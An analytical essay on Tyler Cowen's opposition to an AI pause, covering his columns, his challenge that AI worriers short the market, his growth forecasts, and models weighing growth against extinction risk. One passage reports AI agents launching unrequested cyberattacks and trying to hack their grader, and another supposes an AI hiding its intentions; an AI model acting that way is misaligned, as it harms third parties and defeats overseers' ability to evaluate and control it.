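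A pause would still be hard to carry out. Auditors can't inspect a data center they don't know about, and the line between safety research and research that makes models more capable is often unclear. AI companies also have much more money at stake than the biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974.

Cowen's suspicion that a short pause wouldn't stay short also fits what its advocates want. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this probably wouldn't be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the year to arrange something more durable. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown. If these advocates are right about the danger, a long pause is necessary and Cowen's prediction is no objection to it.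 Otherwise, people could give up decades of growth for very little.

### Cowen's later columns

By May 2024 Cowen thought the argument was nearly over. In *The death of the AI safety movement?* (Cowen 2024), he wrote that the movement "probably peaked in March 2023" with the petition for a pause. He thought the petition was a bad idea and said it "got nowhere".

By 2026 Cowen was less comfortable with American power. In a March column for The Free Press, excerpted in his Marginal Revolution post *The AI arms race*, he wrote that the biggest risk came from governments rather than AI companies. The government with the most powerful AI might become "the bad guy itself". He cited the Vietnam War as evidence that the United States isn't always a force for good, and thought the country might behave worse if nobody could constrain it. He still wanted fast technical progress and capitalism, but with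 careful military procurement and some of the antiwar skepticism of the 1960s and 70s.

This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 essay, which counted a longer period of American dominance among AI's benefits. If an unconstrained United States is dangerous too, a bigger American lead is at best a mixed blessing. Cowen can still consistently oppose a pause, because the government would have to enforce it and could exempt its own military. But the case for racing China now depends on Americans being able to restrain their own country if it wins, and he ended by asking his readers whether they could.

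In August a friend asked Cowen what could stop or significantly slow AI. "Not much", he answered in The Free Press. The threat he mainly considered was a financial crash. Situational Awareness, the hedge fund that Aschenbrenner founded after his exchange with Cowen, had just lost $35 billion in two weeks. This didn't especially worry Cowen. Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst, and he expected the foundations of AI to outlast any company that went bankrupt.

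Cowen's answer is persuasive about bankruptcies, since somebody else can buy the chips, but less so about laws, which could restrict what any owner does with them. He allowed that politics would affect the exact speed of progress. His answer also seems to conflict with his fear in 2023 that a pause might go on indefinitely, because if AI can hardly be slowed, it can't easily be halted for decades. The two views are consistent only if he means that the United States could stop its own progress while AI advanced elsewhere, which again makes China central to his case.

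Cowen isn't against all attempts to direct the technology. In 2026 he signed a statement with hundreds of economists, AI researchers and technology industry figures, including Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz. Ryan Bourne, hosting a Cato Institute podcast, summarized its three propositions:

1. AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.
2. This could bring enormous wealth, but also large-scale job displacement.
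3. Economists and policymakers must act now "to understand the economic effects", and must build the "incentives, guardrails and institutions" to steer AI so that it complements humans and benefits society.

None of this commits Cowen to supporting a pause. Bourne said that at least two signatories favor making companies convince a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it, but the statement was vague enough that people with very different plans could sign it.

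Bourne's guest, the economist John Cochrane, attacked it with arguments much like those Cowen had used against the open letter. He said that governments mostly steer a new technology by slowing it to protect somebody, and that slowing AI in the United States wouldn't slow it in China. He also mocked insisting on steering AI at once while admitting that nobody understands what it will do. That criticism applies to Cowen more than to most signatories, given his radical agnosticism about AI's long-run effects. Cowen could answer that institutions to help displaced workers are useful across many possible futures, but people who want safety rules can say the same about audits.

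### The autumn of 2026

Cowen's 2024 column looks wrong about the movement. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly, and that they were racing toward self-improving superintelligence. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10 percent. Smith observed that researchers had been resigning with similar warnings for years, so the main difference was the size of the audience.

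Days later Amodei published his call to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. Smith reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the former head of DeepMind, quickly agreed with him.

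Smith (2026) wrote in *Roundup #88* on 18 September that AI risk had "exploded onto the national scene" and that the American public was getting scared of it too.

In the Star Tribune column, Cowen had argued that the best way to make AI safe was to build it and deal with problems along the way, "sometimes even in a hurried fashion". The Hugging Face incident is a good test of that claim. Developers discovered a serious problem by building, and it did little harm, as he would have predicted. But Amodei worries that developers may not be able to fix such problems before much more capable systems repeat them, and Cowen's method works only if they can.

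Cowen's opposition to a pause has held up better than his claim that the movement was dead. Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting the training of models, and in November he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. His company would lose a great deal from a halt, but Leicht, who has no apparent stake of that kind, also calls a pause "always a fraught idea" in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026). Leicht prefers pacing because it means choosing a speed and adjusting it, but complains that no one knows what it would involve in practice.

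Politicians also have not rushed to stop AI the way Cowen feared. In the same roundup, Smith listed investors and the Trump administration among the main opponents of even a slowdown, the administration because it worried about economic growth. By the end of November, the White House had gone no further than an accord that, according to Amodei, recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

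On 10 September, Yglesias (2026) wrote in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that Cowen had also been challenging people worried about AI risk to turn their fears into predictions that people could invest in.

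## Do market prices and growth forecasts support Cowen?

Cowen had first issued that challenge in October 2024, in the Marginal Revolution post *Effective Altruists and finance theory*. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible through careful reasoning, and they often worry about AI. Cowen asked why those who expect a catastrophe weren't short the market, which means holding investments that gain when prices fall, such as put options, which pay their holder if an asset's price falls below a set level.

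Cowen listed ten bad excuses, among them "But I don't know when the world is going to end!" and "If the world is ending soon, what do I need money for?", and left readers to work out what was wrong with them. He also argued that market prices offered "zero support" for predictions of doom.

### Who should buy a put?

The argument resumed in August 2026, when Cowen replied to the writer Tom Chivers in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*. Chivers had said that shorting was a terrible idea if AI boosted the economy enormously, as he mostly expected, and pointless if it killed everyone, which he thought was a real possibility. Cowen answered that Chivers could keep most of his money in shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that pay only if prices fall a very long way. If Chivers turned out to be wrong, he could think of the puts as a mistaken insurance policy.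 Cowen suspects that people worried about AI don't buy such puts because, deep down, they know it won't be that bad.

But whether a put is worth buying depends on the chance of a crash, not the chance of extinction. Someone who sees a 20 percent chance of sudden extinction and otherwise expects a boom has no good reason to buy puts, because puts pay nothing in a boom and nobody would be alive to collect after extinction. Someone who sees a 20 percent chance of a crash and no chance of extinction does have a good reason to buy them.

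Prices are also a limited guide to extinction risk, because extinction would make shares, bonds and cash equally worthless, so fear of it gives investors little reason to prefer one to another. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), a repost from the blog Model Thinking, makes this point with a small model in which an investor divides savings among a safe bond, an AI stock and another stock. An investor who expects the world to end soon may want to spend more now, but should divide the remaining savings in the same way as anyone else. But the model assumes that each stock's average return and risk stay constant, so it leaves out a crash before extinction.

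Many people who fear that AI might kill everyone expect it to transform the economy first, and that expectation matters more to an investor. Yglesias wrote that people in AI safety had given him mostly bullish advice, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and some recommended call options on index funds, which pay if the market rises sharply. He conceded it was "a little embarrassing" that their view wasn't easier to tell apart from optimism.

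Cowen doesn't count such investments as evidence of belief, because shares can earn a normal return even if their owner is wrong about AI. That's fair, but short positions are ambiguous too, since an investor might take one out of fear of AI or because AI companies look overpriced. *The AI Skepticism Map* (Tunguz, 2026) names Leopold Aschenbrenner and Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, as investors with heavy short positions on AI.

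### Is there time to cash in?

Cowen's best reply is that most bad scenarios have "intermediate points of great worry and catastrophe", when people could sell their puts at a profit. A critic on Twitter objected that AIs would control all infrastructure before any human started to worry. Cowen answered in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) that the critic was a human and was already worried. He found it absurd to expect evidence such as cyber incidents to pile up without other people noticing and markets reacting.

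This is a good answer to anyone who expects a series of public disasters. It works less well against someone who expects an AI to hide its intentions. That person can believe a disaster is coming without knowing when, just as someone can expect a fraud to stay hidden until the money is gone without knowing when that will happen.

Even if a warning comes, a put pays off only if share prices fall far enough before it expires. Events in early 2026 show this isn't guaranteed. According to the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, fears that AI would hurt software companies left their shares a third below their peak, and IBM's fell 13 percent in one day. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, stayed just short of its record. Investors were worried about competition rather than extinction, but anyone with puts on the whole index would have gained nothing. Cowen argues that if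 worriers don't know which stocks to short, the risk can't be very systemic. That doesn't follow if AI harms most people while making AI companies richer.

The premiums also add up. If severe crashes have a 2 percent chance of happening each year but sellers charge as if the chance were 3 percent, a buyer breaks even on average only if AI raises the yearly chance by at least one percentage point. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction over a decade, and expects a warning they could profit from in half of those cases, would add only about half a point, which is too little to break even. Someone who is almost sure of disaster within the decade, and expects it to be visible in advance, would add several points and should buy.

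Cowen plausibly argues that the premiums on puts may hurt less than they seem to. People who pay them out of savings and then die suddenly haven't had to consume less, and those who live through an AI boom can afford the loss. So his challenge is reasonable for people who think the risk is high and expect visible disasters first. But failing to buy insurance is weak evidence of what people believe. Many homeowners on flood plains know that rivers flood and still have no flood insurance.

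Companies' spending now points to a boom. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that the investment planned through 2027 fits a boom that would multiply AI-sector productivity by about 2.7. This is some evidence of an economic transformation, but it is not evidence about whether people will survive it.

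### How much growth will AI bring?

Cowen expects a modest boom. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) starts from the cost disease, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. As some industries become more efficient, their products get cheaper, and the industries that don't improve take up a growing share of the economy. Much of that share is now government or subsidized services, and Cowen expects these, including universities, to adopt AI slowly.

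He also expects people to become the bottleneck. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients will still have to wait for the Food and Drug Administration to approve the drugs. In what economists call the O-Ring model, the weakest performer determines the result of some kinds of work, just as a basketball team can lose a game because of its worst defender. Once the weakest performers are humans, a smarter AI adds little. Cowen also notes that electricity took up to forty years to spread, and that American growth has rarely stayed far from 2 percent for long.

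Cowen guessed that AI would add half a percentage point to annual growth. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* that he was still forecasting a rise from 2 to 2.5 percent in May 2026. Cowen told a New York audience that 40 to 50 percent of the American economy, including government, health care and universities, would be "very slow to adjust". Even so, he considers half a point a big deal because he thinks it would keep the $39 trillion national debt manageable.

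The slow sectors alone can't explain such a low forecast. If they make up 45 percent of the economy and keep growing at 2 percent, the rest has to grow at only about 2.9 percent for total growth to reach 2.5 percent. If the rest grew at 10 percent, the whole economy would initially grow at 6.4 percent. Cowen's forecast therefore also depends on strong bottlenecks in the industries that readily adopt AI.

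Some simple arithmetic supports Cowen. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, points out that software accounts for about 2 percent of American spending, so making all software free would help but wouldn't bring unlimited growth. AI that could do most other work would matter far more, though it still couldn't create land or natural resources.

The historical argument is less convincing. Dwarkesh Patel asked Cowen in their interview what he would say to a farmer in 2000 BC who cited bottlenecks to dismiss the growth that followed the Industrial Revolution. Cowen replied that he and the farmer would agree it was going to take a long time (reproduced in Assistant Village Idiot, 2025). That answer would have been right for more than three thousand years, but someone who gave it in 1750, shortly before the jump that led to two percent growth, would soon have been wrong.

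Zvi Mowshowitz, responding to the same interview, accused Cowen of a "Lump of Intelligence fallacy". He named it after the lump of labor fallacy, the mistaken idea that there is a fixed amount of work to do. If people keep finding new uses for intelligence, a larger supply needn't lose its value, and some of it can be used to get around the bottlenecks, as when an AI designs a faster drug trial. Cowen can reply that someone still has to approve the trial and patients still have to take the drug. Both points are plausible, and they support a forecast above 2.5 percent better than they support a forecast of explosive growth.

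Moll and Imas (2026) reach roughly the same conclusion in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* The two economists expect AI's capabilities to keep exploding, but consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They dispute much higher forecasts from people in the industry. Dario Amodei has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, Aschenbrenner 30 percent or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas an economy that doubles in a year.

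Moll and Imas suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich would take growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich would take 16.6 percent. They accept that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth, because machines that replace workers remove labor as a limit. In practice, automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending on what machines make rather than on scarce goods or human company. Firms would need customers, cyberattacks would have to do little damage, and AI would have to automate research. They doubt that all of this will happen, and have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

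The gap between their baseline and Cowen's forecast is large. After 15 years, growth of 2.5 percent a year would leave Americans about 8 percent richer than growth of 2 percent would, while growth of 4.5 percent would leave them 44 percent richer.

None of this shows that AI is safe. Cowen says his forecast doesn't rest on pessimism about the models' future abilities, and the bottlenecks he describes limit production more than danger. Hackers, for example, don't need the regulatory approval that can delay a cure for years.

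### What would a delay cost?

If AI is expected to add little to growth, a short pause also loses little output. Suppose, in an example that is not Cowen's, that AI permanently raises annual growth from 2 to 2.5 percent. After a century, income is about 63 percent higher than without AI, since (1.025/1.02)^100 = 1.63. If a pause delays the faster growth by six months, later output is only about 0.25 percent lower, and the gain after a century is 62.7 percent instead of 63.1. If the value of the future is proportional to output, and extinction reduces it to nothing, cutting extinction risk by about 0.25 percentage points offsets the loss from the delay.

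Longer pauses and faster growth change the result. The table gives the share of later output lost to a pause if growth without AI is 2 percent.

| Growth with AI | Six months | Ten years | Thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Cowen) | 0.24% | 5% | 14% |
| 4.5% (middle of Moll and Imas's range) | 1.2% | 22% | 52% |
| 15% (top of Amodei's range) | 6% | 70% | 97% |

Each percentage is also the lowest extinction risk that could justify the pause, assuming the pause would remove that risk entirely. On Cowen's forecast, a thirty-year pause can't be justified at the 5 percent risk Aschenbrenner estimated in 2023, but it might be at Scott Alexander's estimate of 33 percent. A pause that doesn't reduce the risk is a loss even if it lasts only six months, and it does further harm if less careful developers take the lead.

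The table assumes that the faster growth never ends. If growth eventually levels off, a delay postpones the benefits without permanently shrinking the economy. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) considers such a case. Bostrom estimates that every second of delay in settling nearby galaxies forgoes at least ten trillion possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades wastes only a tiny fraction of the time that extinction would waste. He concludes that, for a utilitarian who counts possible future people, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

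Even if civilization lasts only 750 years, around Cowen's best case, and every year counts equally, cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is still worth a delay of seven and a half years.

### How much is extra wealth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, drops the assumption that value rises in proportion to output. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent for every year people use it but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He made up the risk to show how the trade-off works. A year of life in the United States is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in a year, so a 1 percent chance of death is as bad as losing about 6 percent of consumption. That is less than the 10 percent gain, so using the AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to their consumption,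 and they should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

How soon they reach that point depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, which economists call logarithmic utility, people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, 57 percent richer, having taken a 4 percent risk. In the second case, wellbeing has a ceiling that is only a sixth above the present American level on Jones's figures, so no amount of wealth can justify a large gamble. But even under logarithmic utility, people should stop at once if the yearly risk is 2 percent.

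In a second model, Jones asks how large a one-time risk people should accept to raise growth from 2 percent to 10 percent. The limit is 35 percent with nearly logarithmic utility, and 4.9 percent if each doubling of consumption adds half as much utility as the last. Replacing the 10 percent with Cowen's 2.5 percent lowers the limits to about 3.4 percent and 0.8 percent. Since Cowen concedes that more wealth adds only modestly to the welfare of comfortable people, the lower limit seems to fit his view of welfare better, though not the value he places on creativity and discovery.

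In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar result for an AI that takes over the economy. They compare growth of 1.75 percent under human control with much faster growth after a takeover that may cause extinction, either immediately or later. If wellbeing has a ceiling, a government acting for everyone's benefit would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might prefer not to build the AI if some risk remained. Abundance can outweigh the danger only if wellbeing can rise without limit, and even then safety is worth a lot of money. They caution that their estimates of people's attitude to risk come from individual choices, which may be a poor guide to how humanity should treat its own extinction. Cowen could accept their call for more alignment research without supporting a pause.

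Medical progress could justify much more risk than wealth does. If AI also doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, Jones's limit on acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. With Cowen's growth forecast and the same gain in life expectancy, the limit is still about 26 percent, so nearly all the case for accepting that much risk comes from longer lives. Cowen expects people to live much longer, but he also cites drug approval as an example of a bottleneck.

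The discount rate affects Jones's limit too. Caring more about the distant future pushes the limit toward zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because extinction destroys more of what people value. If AI does lengthen lives, caring more about the distant future raises the limit above 90 percent in one of his examples, because many later generations also benefit.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the medical argument further by counting only people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes superintelligence could give them 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life unless the chance of killing everyone were above 97 percent. When waiting makes AI safer, he finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, though it can be much longer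 if the risk is high and safety work is slow. He favors reaching AGI quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment, but warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Cowen reposted the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

The same arithmetic would justify killing 96 percent of people today so that the remaining 4 percent could live for 1,400 years. It also leaves out later generations, whose welfare Cowen wants to count almost fully. His case for growth depends on concern for those generations, so he can't easily use this arithmetic against a pause without giving up that concern.
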